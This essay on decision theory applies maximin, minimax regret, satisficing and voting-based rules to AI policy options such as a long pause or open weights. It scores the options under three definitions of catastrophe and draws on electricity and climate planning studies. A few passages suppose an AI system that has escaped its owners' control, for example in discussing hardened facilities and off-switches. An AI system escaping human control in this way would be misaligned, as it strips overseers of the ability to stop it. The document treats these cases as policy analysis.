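- The long pause beats continuing as now by two votes to one, with only the member for curtailed potential against.
- Continuing as now beats open weights by two votes to one, with only the member for permanent disempowerment against.
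- Open weights beat the long pause by two votes to one, with only the member for extinction against.

The votes form a cycle, so the option the committee chooses depends on the order of the votes. Although each member gives the definitions definite weights, the committee as a whole has no weights that we could infer from its choice.

A Bayesian would say that this is a reason for the committee to agree on weights, because otherwise whoever sets the agenda decides the policy. The members might reply that they disagree about the weights, and that averaging them equally would narrowly favor the pause. They could still use the earlier result about mixtures to reject the single project as a compromise without agreeing on any weights, because all three members would expect to do better under the 70–30 lottery between pausing and continuing.

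### Measures proposed as good on any view

Some proposals are supposed to avoid these disputes because they would help whatever happens. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, research and industry met in the US Capitol to discuss advanced AI and what they called "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes the meeting, uses the term for steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions about when advanced AI will arrive or what it will do.

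The participants used "no regret" in a weaker sense than a decision theorist would. In the stricter sense, an option with no regret under every definition would have to match the best score in every column. In the worked example those scores are 85, 90 and 75, and no option comes close to matching all three. The participants meant that taking these steps is better than not taking them. That is a claim of dominance across different predictions about AI, not across definitions of catastrophe, so people who define catastrophe differently could still disagree about a measure that passes this test.

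The Federation drew up six policy options for discussion and did not claim that any participant endorsed them. Not all of their likely effects under the three definitions are good.

| Measure | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs based on what AI systems can do | Helps: earlier notice of danger | Little effect on a gradual loss of control, which may never trip an alarm | Little direct effect |
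| Government capacity to test AI systems | Helps: finds dangers sooner | Mixed: a check on companies, but more power for the state | Depends on what restrictions follow |
| War games and contingency plans | Helps: faster response | Mixed: emergency plans can concentrate authority | Little direct effect |
| Regular information-sharing with developers | Helps: officials hear of incidents | Mixed: officials may grow too close to a few firms | Little direct effect |
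| A central government hub for AI risk | Helps: less confusion in a crisis | Mixed: one body joins intelligence with operational planning | Little direct effect |
| Closer coordination with allies | Probably helps, unless rivals see a hostile bloc | Mixed: more governments have a say, but still only a few | Depends on what limits they agree |

The column for permanent disempowerment is the most difficult, because nearly all of these steps strengthen the government. The participants seem to have considered some of this. They thought a Manhattan Project for AI was infeasible and possibly counterproductive, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the proposed hub as a way to coordinate agencies without centralizing control over AI development. Whether the hub would keep to that role depends on how institutions behave, and people who fear a takeover by a small group will probably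 be the hardest to reassure.

Less obviously, testing capacity helps keep a joint pause between rival states possible. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly decides whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A state can't prove to a rival that it is holding back if it can't see what its own companies are doing, and audits, incident reports and registers of computing power help it see. Someone who gives a pause a low score under curtailed potential may consider it a drawback to keep that option open.

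Protecting whistleblowers looks safer. Dean Ball, who opposes regulating AI for now, thinks such protection and transparency requirements would help in almost any future (*Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*). An employee who can speak out safely might reveal a dangerous model or an executive's attempt to seize power, and it is hard to see how this would make the long-term future worse. Broader transparency rules are more doubtful, since published details could help someone misuse a system.

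Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race between the United States and China could lead to disaster, because each side expects the winner to gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid catastrophe during the race and keep as many long-term options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

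The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack might destroy its weapons before it could use them. By the late 1960s, enough weapons could survive a first strike that leaders no longer had to respond at once. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare developing AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where the government has little control over the current and should concentrate on keeping the boat upright.

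The case for Rideout is strongest where the danger is a war between great powers, because avoiding such a war would probably be good under all three definitions. But the case focuses mainly on geopolitics, and its authors acknowledge that AI raises other concerns. If extinction is more likely to come from an American company losing control of its own system, a strategy that leaves the pace of development alone would do little to prevent it. Such a strategy would also do little to prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen in a country at peace with a thriving AI industry.

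Resilience could make matters worse if it makes AI systems harder to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to dominate the world or escape control. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Mazarr, argues for a separate strategy that includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities to prevent such attacks. A hardened facility is also harder to shut down if the system inside it has escaped its owners' control.

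How much this matters depends on whether sabotage would have worked. Mazarr thinks neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that nobody would know when to attack. If he is right, hardening the sites gives up little and makes war less likely. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, hardening removes a last defense against extinction and permanent disempowerment. The same question applies to Rideout to the extent that it protects AI facilities in this way.

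RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends making resilience across society the goal because experts disagree so much about where AI is going. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Since society can't recover from extinction or permanent disempowerment, resilience can help with those outcomes only by stopping smaller shocks from growing into them.

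*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) tests the idea on four scenarios, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the reverse is true. Resilience helps in all four, and matters more as the costs rise. In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5% less damage from it eventually overtakes the country that got it first. But the scenarios do not include human extinction, and Jackson sets aside how gains and losses are distributed among groups within a country, which is a large part of permanent disempowerment. His results support resilience as a hedge against accidents, but they do not show that it is good under all three definitions.

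Two of Jackson's specific recommendations do better than the general idea. He wants operators of power grids and other infrastructure to keep ways of running it without AI, and data centers to be able to switch off one misbehaving system without shutting down everything else. Both would make it easier to contain a dangerous system, and the first would also preserve some of the leverage people lose as AI takes over their work. Some efficiency would be lost, but that seems unlikely to reduce the value of the long-term future by much.

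Even measures that pass under every definition do not settle the main choice. If a package of them added 5 points to every score for continuing as now, the new scores would be 30, 50 and 80. Continuing would still score 55 points below the long pause under extinction, and 40 points below open weights under permanent disempowerment.

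## Choosing by the worst outcome or by the largest regret

Dominance leaves four options in the worked example: continuing as now, the long pause, open weights and the single project. Someone with weights for the three definitions can pick the option with the highest weighted total, but anyone who refuses to give weights needs another rule. The two best-known rules are maximin and minimax regret, which lead to different choices in this example.

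### Maximin and Savage's complaint

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. With w(c, s) again standing for the score of option c under definition s, the rule solves

max over c in C of [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ]

The lowest scores are 25 for continuing as now, 30 for the long pause, 20 for open weights and 35 for the single project, so maximin picks the single project. (Planners who work with costs instead of scores call the same rule minimax cost, because they look for the smallest worst cost.)

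Maximin compares only the lowest score of each option. It ranks the single project above the pause because the pause's lowest score is 5 points below the project's, even though the pause scores 20 points more under extinction and 25 more under permanent disempowerment.

In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage criticized the pessimism of considering only worst cases, as Dominitz and Manski recount. The problem is clearest when one scenario is bad whatever anyone does. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives the example of a planner deciding how much electricity generation Britain needs. In one scenario, the country switches its home heating to hydrogen, which requires expensive infrastructure unrelated to power stations. The cost of that infrastructure could still determine how many power stations the planner would build under minimax cost.

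The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the analyst adds a scenario in which a dangerous AI system has already escaped and no policy makes much difference. The pause and the single project score 5, continuing as now scores 6 and open weights score 8. Maximin now picks open weights because they score 2 points more than continuing as now in a scenario that is nearly hopeless under every policy.

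In 1954 Savage further objected that someone following maximin might choose to ignore even extensive information, as *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses. With the hopeless scenario included, research on how the options would perform in all the other scenarios could not raise the lowest score above 8, so a government using maximin would have no reason to pay for it. Savage recommended minimax regret instead, though Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw.

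### When worst-case reasoning misleads

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should generally avoid the maximin rule because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He allows some exceptions. For instance, it may make sense to eliminate the worst case if it is very bad and not improbable, but then conventional cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same thing.

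A later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024), deals with cases where regulators can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Sunstein starts from three features that the philosopher John Rawls thought made maximin reasonable: reliable probabilities are missing, the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options could have outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

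Sunstein's main objection is to the part about gains. If people would lose almost nothing by avoiding a possible catastrophe, they should avoid it, and they hardly need the rule to know that. But in most real disputes they would lose a lot. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

He also imagines a society that faces many hazards. Some might be catastrophic, but nobody can say how likely they are. Others would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, and some of these have a 90% chance of happening. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left for the harms it can confidently expect.

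Sunstein rejects economists' common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. He argues that the objection compares a tiny chance of disaster with a near-certain gain, and so assumes probabilities that are missing. He thinks, however, that cases with no usable probabilities at all are rare. He would rather ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what people lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when that difference is large and the losses are modest, and it misleads when the worst cases are about equally bad and one option offers much more.

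On that test, maximin misleads in the worked example. A government that chose the single project over the pause would raise its lowest score by 5 points, but score 20 points lower under extinction and 25 lower under permanent disempowerment. Someone could still defend the choice by arguing that the difference between 30 and 35 is unusually important, perhaps because 35 is just enough for a tolerable future, but they would need to justify that judgement about the scores separately.

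### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative measures each option against what was achievable. It solves

min over c in C of [ max over s in S of ( max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

Option c's regret under definition s is the innermost maximum minus c's own score. In the worked example, the best scores are 85, 90 and 75.

| Option | Regret: extinction | Regret: permanent disempowerment | Regret: curtailed potential | Largest regret |
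|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 60 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| Long pause | 0 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Open weights | 65 | 0 | 15 | 65 |
| Single project | 20 | 55 | 35 | 55 |

Minimax regret picks the long pause. Adding the hopeless scenario would not change this, because every option there is within 3 points of the best. Anderson and Zachary consider this one of the rule's main attractions, since it gives weight to the scenarios where the decision matters. They also compared the two rules on random problems, each with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under minimax cost (0.343).

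The pause wins because its largest regret, 45 points of lost potential, is smaller than that of any other option, not because the rule favors caution. If continuing as now scored 86 instead of 75 under curtailed potential, the pause's largest regret would be 56, and the single project would win with 55.

### Regret over rival values

In Savage's version, the chooser doesn't know the state of the world. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, describe a version for a chooser who doesn't know which values to apply. They imagine software that makes decisions for a user and knows only that the user's utility function, which gives each decision a value, belongs to some set U. For a decision d and a utility function u,

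R(d, u) = [ max over d′ of u(d′) ] − u(d)

MR(d, U) = max over u in U of R(d, u)

The software recommends the decision with the smallest MR. This works for rival definitions of catastrophe without treating each definition as a state of the world. If U contains three functions, one for each definition, the calculation is the same as the one in the table of regrets.

This version can also help people who partly agree about weights. The person described earlier, who would accept any weight from 0.2 to 0.5 on extinction, could not decide between the pause and open weights. Minimax regret can compare these options by treating each weighting as a possible utility function. At a weight of 0.2, open weights total 64 and the pause 53, so the pause has a regret of 11. At 0.5, the pause totals 65 and open weights 47.5, so open weights have a regret of 17.5. These are the largest regrets for each option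 across the range, and the other two options do worse, so the pause is the minimax regret choice.

If people agree on nothing, U could contain every possible weighting of the three definitions. The largest regrets would then be the same as in the original table, because an option's regret under a mixture of definitions cannot exceed its largest regret under a single definition.

Hyafil and Boutilier assume that the user has a true utility function, and that further questions could narrow the set of possible functions. Many people would deny that any one definition of catastrophe is the true one. They can still use the arithmetic, but they would have to interpret an option's largest regret as the biggest complaint that anyone could make against it using one of the disputed definitions.

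### What a point is worth

The largest regret depends on how the analyst weighs regrets in different columns against each other. Suppose the analyst multiplies every score under curtailed potential by k, so that a point there counts for k points elsewhere. The pause's regret in that column becomes 45k, while the single project's largest regret stays at 55 until k is well above 1. Minimax regret therefore picks the pause when k is below 55/45 (about 1.22), the single project when k is between 55/45 and 60/35 (about 1.71), and continuing as now when k is higher.

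Maximin is sensitive to k as well, and so is a weighted total that starts from equal weights.

| Value of k | Minimax regret | Maximin | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Long pause | Continue as now | Long pause |
| 1 | Long pause | Single project | Long pause |
| 1.2 | Long pause | Long pause | Open weights |
| 1.5 | Single project | Long pause | Open weights |
| 2 | Continue as now | Long pause | Open weights |
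| 3 | Continue as now | Long pause | Continue as now |

At k = 1.5, minimax regret and maximin have swapped their original answers. Raising k helps the pause under maximin by raising its lowest score, but hurts it under minimax regret by widening the gap between the pause and the best option under curtailed potential. An advocate who wanted to give more importance to humanity's long-term potential would therefore need to know which rule the government was using to tell whether a higher k would help.

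Defenders of minimax regret can reply that weighted totals have the same problem with scale. The equal-weight choice changes from the pause to open weights at a k of about 1.17, slightly before the minimax regret choice changes. This reply seems right, so the problem of scale is not a reason to switch to weighted totals.

Rescaling every column so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 100 still sets an exchange rate between the columns. In the worked example, it makes 45 points of potential worth as much as 65 points of extinction. Minimax regret then selects continuing as now, which has a largest regret of 92. The pause, open weights and the single project each come last under one definition, so each has a largest regret of 100. Nobody argued for this exchange rate. It depends on which options are listed, and it would change if an analyst added one with a new best or worst score.

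Publishing the values of k at which the choice changes would be more useful. People who think a point of potential is worth no more than 1.2 points elsewhere could then support the pause without agreeing on an exact rate. Anyone whose rate is close to the eightfold rate implied by MacAskill's illustrative figures would know that, on these scores, the rule favors continuing as now.

### What else is on the list

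Adding an option can also change the choice, even if that option is not itself chosen. Suppose the analyst includes acceleration, in which governments subsidize faster AI development and remove most restrictions. It scores 5 under extinction, 20 under permanent disempowerment and 95 under curtailed potential. Neither rule would pick it, since its lowest score is 5 and its largest regret is 80. It can have the highest weighted total only if curtailed potential gets more than half the weight.

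Yet acceleration raises the best score under curtailed potential from 75 to 95, which adds 20 points to every other option's regret in that column. The pause's largest regret rises from 45 to 65, while the single project's stays at 55, so the choice switches from the pause to the single project. No set of weights could justify that switch. The pause trails the single project by at most 10 points in any column, but the single project trails the pause by as much as 25.

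Such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Maximin satisfies the principle and would still pick the single project, because its lowest score is still 35. Anderson and Zachary show that people can exploit this violation under minimax regret. If an option is the best under at least one scenario, someone can always design an extra option that makes the original one win. This is a practical worry when private companies propose the projects that a public body will choose between.

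In the worked example, supporters of continuing as now could add an option that scores 0, 100 and 95. The maximum regret for continuing would still be 60, while the other three original options would each have a maximum regret of 65. Supporters of open weights could not do the same, because their option would always have a larger maximum regret than continuing unless they added an option that scored above 100, the scale's upper limit. A scale with fixed limits therefore prevents some manipulation, but not all of it.

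Supporters of minimax regret can answer that acceleration is not irrelevant. If it is available, a government that pauses gives up 65 points of potential rather than 45, and a measure of missed opportunities ought to include that. Otherwise, it should not be on the list. They could also challenge acceleration's scores, since 95 under curtailed potential and 5 under extinction make sense together only for someone who expects AI successors to use the future very well. These answers are reasonable, but they shift the argument to which options are feasible, and people who favor different policies are likely to disagree about that too.

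Adding an option can change the choice only in some cases. Anderson and Zachary summarize eight axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice, unless it is itself chosen, if in each scenario some existing option is at least as good. Acceleration mattered because it scored 95 under curtailed potential, higher than any existing option. If it had scored 75 or less there, it would have changed nothing. For the same reason, the dominated lone pause has no effect on the regret of any other option.

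Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best, because one extreme option has less influence on a median. They think this could reduce gaming, though they do not claim that it restores independence. It works badly on a list as short as this one. Among the four surviving options, choosing by median regret leads to the single project. If the analyst puts the lone pause back on the list, the medians shift and the choice changes to continuing as now, even though nobody has a reason to choose the lone pause.

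Their mathematical results suggest that no adjustment of this kind will fully solve the problem. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule combines each option's ordinary regrets into one number that changes smoothly and never improves when a regret grows. If the rule also satisfies independence, it must be equivalent to minimizing expected loss under some set of probabilities. Anyone who wants to choose by regret therefore has to accept either probability weights or a ranking that depends on which options are listed.

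Minimax regret can also give different recommendations depending on whether a government considers measures separately or together. In Anderson and Zachary's example, there are two identical projects and two scenarios. Going ahead with each project costs 3 in the first scenario, and not going ahead costs 4 in the second. If each project is considered alone, it should go ahead, because a largest regret of 3 is better than 4. If they are considered together, doing neither has a largest regret of 8, doing both has 6 and doing only one has 4, so the rule recommends only one. Two agencies that each applied the rule correctly to one project would therefore do both, although a single agency responsible for both would do only one.

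Repeating a column, unlike adding an option, cannot change a minimax regret choice. It can change the choice of an analyst who weights every column equally. If supporters of the curtailed-potential definition entered it twice under slightly different names, open weights would score 57.5, continuing as now 55 and the pause 51.25, so the pause would fall from first place to third. This property of minimax regret is useful when nobody can say how many distinct definitions there are, or when several groups hold versions of the same view.

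### Least worst regret in electricity planning

Planners have used minimax regret for flood defenses, waste management and energy, often under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary describe its appeal for public bodies, whose decisions can make or lose a lot of money for particular companies. Following a fixed procedure makes it harder to accuse officials of favoritism, and minimax regret doesn't require them to defend any probabilities.

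Their main case is a 2015 report by National Grid ESO, which then ran Britain's electricity system. The company had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Each additional megawatt would cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand would count as a £17,000 loss. The report used five main scenarios for how supply and demand would develop, plus 14 variations for possibilities such as a severe winter or a different level of renewable generation.

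The analysis produced a figure of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios together were enough to produce the same figure. Both were among the 14 variations, and they were the most extreme cases, one with higher costs than all the others and one with lower costs. The company could have changed any of the other 17 scenarios, including all five of its main ones, without affecting the recommendation, provided none became more extreme than those two.

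The British result reflects a general property of minimax regret. When planners choose a single quantity, such as capacity, and the cost curves have a suitable shape, at most two scenarios determine the answer. When they choose n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios do. Anderson and Zachary think a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may instead make an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. A government-appointed panel raised a similar concern in 2021 about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. National Grid ESO did examine the influence of its variations in detail in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up.

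The limit on the number of scenarios does not apply to a choice from a short list. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three possible projects and five scenarios in which removing any scenario changes the decision. In the worked example, removing a scenario changes the decision only in some cases. Minimax regret would pick open weights without the extinction column and the single project without the permanent disempowerment column, but it would still pick the pause without the curtailed potential column.

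Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise for planners who distrust their extreme scenarios but don't want to assign a probability to every scenario. The planner groups each extreme scenario with a core one and states only that the extreme one is less likely. The rule then uses the worst set of probabilities consistent with those statements, so an extreme scenario can no longer determine the answer without its core counterpart. An analyst could similarly require that an eccentric definition of catastrophe never receive more weight than the mainstream definition it resembles. People who hold the eccentric definition might object to someone else classifying it that way.

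### Regret across 100 climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a July 2026 preprint by Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, applies minimax regret on a much larger scale. It examines how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. Economists usually address this with models that compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, but they disagree about how to build those models.

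The team built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five ways of estimating the damage from warming. For each model they calculated the path of emissions cuts up to 2300 with the highest expected welfare, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then calculated each policy's regret in all 100 models and picked the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

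That policy reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and then quickly starts removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C. Under the chosen policy, it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C.

The rule favored fast cuts because emitting too much carbon led to much more regret than emitting too little. Policies that emitted about 500 billion tonnes more than was optimal in a given model had about four times the average regret of policies that emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times the largest regret. If emitting too little had led to more regret, the same rule would have recommended slower cuts. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that minimax regret will generally favor an AI pause.

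The highest regrets came from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently, rather than reducing output only in the year of the damage. These models use estimates from a 2015 study by Burke and colleagues, which also imply that warming benefits cold countries. Over several centuries, the benefits to countries such as Finland and Mongolia could grow to thousands of times the size of their economies. Rennels and colleagues considered this unreasonable and capped the gains at 500% of a country's output. The cap is sensible, but it means that the scenarios that most affect the answer depend heavily on judgement. The team also had few cost estimates to choose from. Their two sets of cost assumptions come from the same earlier model and differ only in when large-scale carbon removal becomes possible.

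Since minimax regret depends on extremes, the team also ranked the policies by mean regret across the 100 models. The policy with the lowest mean regret was nearly identical to the minimax regret policy until 2050, when both reached zero emissions, but it took several decades longer to start removing more carbon dioxide than people emit. The recommendation for the next 25 years therefore seems less dependent on a single extreme model.

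It also complicates the study's main claim, that aversion to regret leads to faster cuts than maximizing expected welfare. Rennels and colleagues support this claim with a separate policy that treats all 100 models as equally likely and maximizes average welfare. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy. But minimizing mean regret is the same as maximizing average welfare with equal probabilities, as Anderson and Zachary point out for costs. The best achievable welfare in each model does not depend on the policy chosen, so subtracting it does not change how the policies rank.

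The policy with the lowest mean regret therefore also has the highest average welfare among the 100 candidates, and it reaches zero by 2050. The slower policy was also chosen for the highest average welfare, but the team optimized it separately, so it was not one of those candidates. Aversion to regret therefore cannot explain the thirty-year gap between the two policies. The gap may come from the limited set of candidates, or from average welfare varying little over a wide range of dates.

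## Requiring an acceptable result under each definition

Maximin and minimax regret each look for the best option by some measure. Satisficing asks only for an option that is good enough. The analyst sets a pass mark m(s) for each definition s, and option c passes under that definition if w(c, s) ≥ m(s). The rule has two forms:

- Strict form: accept an option only if it passes under every definition.
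- Counting form: choose the option that passes under the largest number of definitions.

If all three definitions have the same mark, the four surviving options pass this many times:

| Pass mark | Continue as now | Long pause | Open weights | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

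With a pass mark of 35, only the single project passes under all three definitions. At 30, the long pause also passes. Above 35, no option passes under all three, so the options can only be compared by how many definitions they pass under. At 60, the pause and open weights tie with two passes each, but the pause scores exactly 60 under permanent disempowerment and open weights score exactly 60 under curtailed potential. At 61, each would lose a pass, and all four options would tie with one.

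An analyst who keeps raising the common mark until only one option passes under every definition will end up with the maximin choice, which here is the single project, with a lowest score of 35. The strict form differs from maximin only if the mark is set in some other way. With a mark of 30, for example, a government could choose the pause, whereas maximin would require the single project.

Each definition can also have its own pass mark. This avoids the need for an exchange rate between the columns but gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Only the long pause would pass with marks of 85, 60 and 30, and only continuing as now would pass with marks of 25, 45 and 75. Because none of the four options dominates another, the analyst can make any of them the only one to pass by using its scores as the marks.

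### Three meanings of satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a way of searching. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* illustrates it with a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound. The shopper checks apples one at a time and buys the first that qualifies. This saves effort, but the result depends on the order of the search. With a pass mark of 30, a government that searched this way would adopt either the pause or the single project, whichever it studied first. Saving effort also matters less when the stakes are high, since few people would buy an apple orchard in seconds to avoid a few hours of looking.

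The philosopher Michael Slote used the word for a claim about ethics and rationality. He argued that people may sometimes choose a satisfactory outcome even when they know they could have a better one without any further sacrifice. In his example, which Mogensen and Thorstad recount, a dying man in a fairy tale receives a wish and asks for his family to be comfortably off, although he could have asked for them to be richer and would have preferred that.

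Robust satisficing, which RAND researchers recommend for deep uncertainty, compares the available options and favors the one that does acceptably well across the widest range of cases. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is closer to Slote's idea than to Simon's, because it does not involve a search. That raises the worry that it might permit dominated options. In the worked example, one developer pausing alone meets a threshold of 40 under two definitions, and no option does so under more, although continuing as now is better under every definition. Mogensen and Thorstad respond by treating an acceptable result as necessary for a reasonable choice, but not sufficient. An analyst can then discard dominated options separately.

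They also ask what could support the norm. If it is a rule of thumb, it needs a record of success, but nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way, so they conclude that its appeal has to come mainly from how reasonable it seems in itself. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* more readily defends methods for deep uncertainty as rules of thumb, and argues that institutions would often be rational to use them.

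### Entering one definition twice

The counting form has a problem that the strict form largely avoids. It can arise when an analyst keeps the pass mark at 60 but enters one definition as two identical columns.

| Definition entered twice | Continue as now | Long pause | Open weights | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Extinction | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
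| Curtailed potential | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Splitting the extinction definition into two copies makes the long pause win, and splitting the curtailed potential definition makes open weights win, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The strict form gives the same answer with or without the copies, because an option passes under both copies or neither.

Splitting a column can change the answer if the new columns have different scores. For example, if an analyst split curtailed potential by whether restrictions lapse or persist, the pause would score only 10 in one of the new columns and would fail if the pass mark were 30.

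An obvious response is to insist that duplicating a column must never affect a choice. Maskin considers this the property that best captures complete ignorance. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that it conflicts with other principles that are hard to give up. His proof is about states of the world, and it works in the same way for definitions:

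1. Option x scores 2 under one definition and 1 under another, while option y scores 1 and 2. If neither definition has priority, x and y are equally good.
2. Split the second definition into two copies. Now x scores 2, 1, 1 and y scores 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good.
3. Add an option z that scores 2, 2, 1. If adding an option doesn't change how the others compare, x and y remain equal. And z has the same scores as y in a different order, so z and y are equally good.
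4. It follows that z and x are equally good. But z matches x in two columns and beats it in the third, so z should be better.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities is sensitive to how the analyst divides the possibilities. Maximin avoids this sensitivity only because the last step of the argument doesn't hold for it, since x and z have the same lowest score. The last step also fails for strict satisficing, which treats all options that pass in every case as equally acceptable.

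*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains an older result by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If a rule is unaffected by splitting and by the order of the columns, and meets two other mild conditions, it can depend only on each option's best and worst scores. Such a rule would rate open weights, with scores of 20, 90 and 60, no higher than an option with 20, 90 and 25. A rule that counts passes cannot work this way, because the middle score often decides the count.

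If the result has to depend on how definitions are split, the analyst needs a principled way to divide them. Gustafsson tentatively suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The equivalent for definitions would be to merge two columns if every possible option scored the same in both. This would remove exact copies and restore the tie at 60. It would do little about near copies, which are more likely in practice. For example, one account of curtailed potential might include animal welfare while another left it out, and the two would stay separate because some possible option would score differently under them. Gustafsson acknowledges that his principle would probably increase the number of states enormously.

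An analyst could instead let a definition count partially. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) develops a framework in which a state can belong to the set of possibilities to some degree, whereas in ordinary decision theory it is either in or out. If two near copies of the curtailed potential definition each had a membership of one half, and the analyst counted passes in proportion, splitting the definition in two would no longer affect the result. Bayesians would point out that a membership used this way is hard to tell apart from a weight.

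### The comparison with approval voting

Mogensen and Thorstad defend a version of the counting form by comparing it with an election. They consider a person whose evidence rules out some probability assignments but leaves many open. Philosophers sometimes picture the remaining assignments as a committee in which each member holds one assignment and uses it to calculate every option's expected value. Maximin would then rank each option by the lowest expected value that any member gives it. Mogensen and Thorstad object that one or two extreme members should not have that much power when most of the committee disagrees. The British recommendation on generating capacity had a similar fault, because two of the 19 scenarios determined it.

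If the number of members on each side should matter, the committee needs a voting method. Martin Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, is one possibility. It considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the states, treats all the assignments equally, and chooses the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe this as plurality voting, in which each member votes for one favorite. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find acceptable. If R is the committee and μ measures the size of any part of it, the two methods give option o these values:

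- Domain criterion: μ(the members of R for whom o has the highest expected value)
- Robust satisficing: μ(the members of R for whom o has a satisfactory expected value)

Plurality voting works poorly when similar candidates split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If the ballot offers two mixtures and their supporters divide evenly, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%.

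The same thing can happen in the worked example under Starr's criterion, which selects the option that has the highest weighted total for the largest share of possible weightings of the three definitions. The long pause has the highest total for 45% of weightings, open weights for 39% and continuing as now for 16%. If a stricter pause that scores 87, 58 and 28 is added, it beats the original pause whenever extinction has more than half the weight. The stricter pause then has the highest total for 25% of weightings and the original for 20%, so open weights is selected with the same 39% as before.

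Approval voting avoids this problem if the standard for approval doesn't depend on what else is on the ballot. It then satisfies a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives that the economist Amartya Sen called property α. With a fixed pass mark of 30, adding the stricter pause doesn't change how many times the original pause or any other option passes.

RAND's researchers usually define an acceptable result by its regret, which depends on which policies are on the list. If a regret of up to 55 points is acceptable, the long pause and the single project both pass under all three definitions. Adding acceleration to the list raises the pause's regret under curtailed potential to 65, so only the single project still passes under all three. Mogensen and Thorstad take this dependence on the list as a reason to reject regret-based thresholds. They think spoilers matter even more here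 than in elections, since an analyst can divide any policy into any number of versions.

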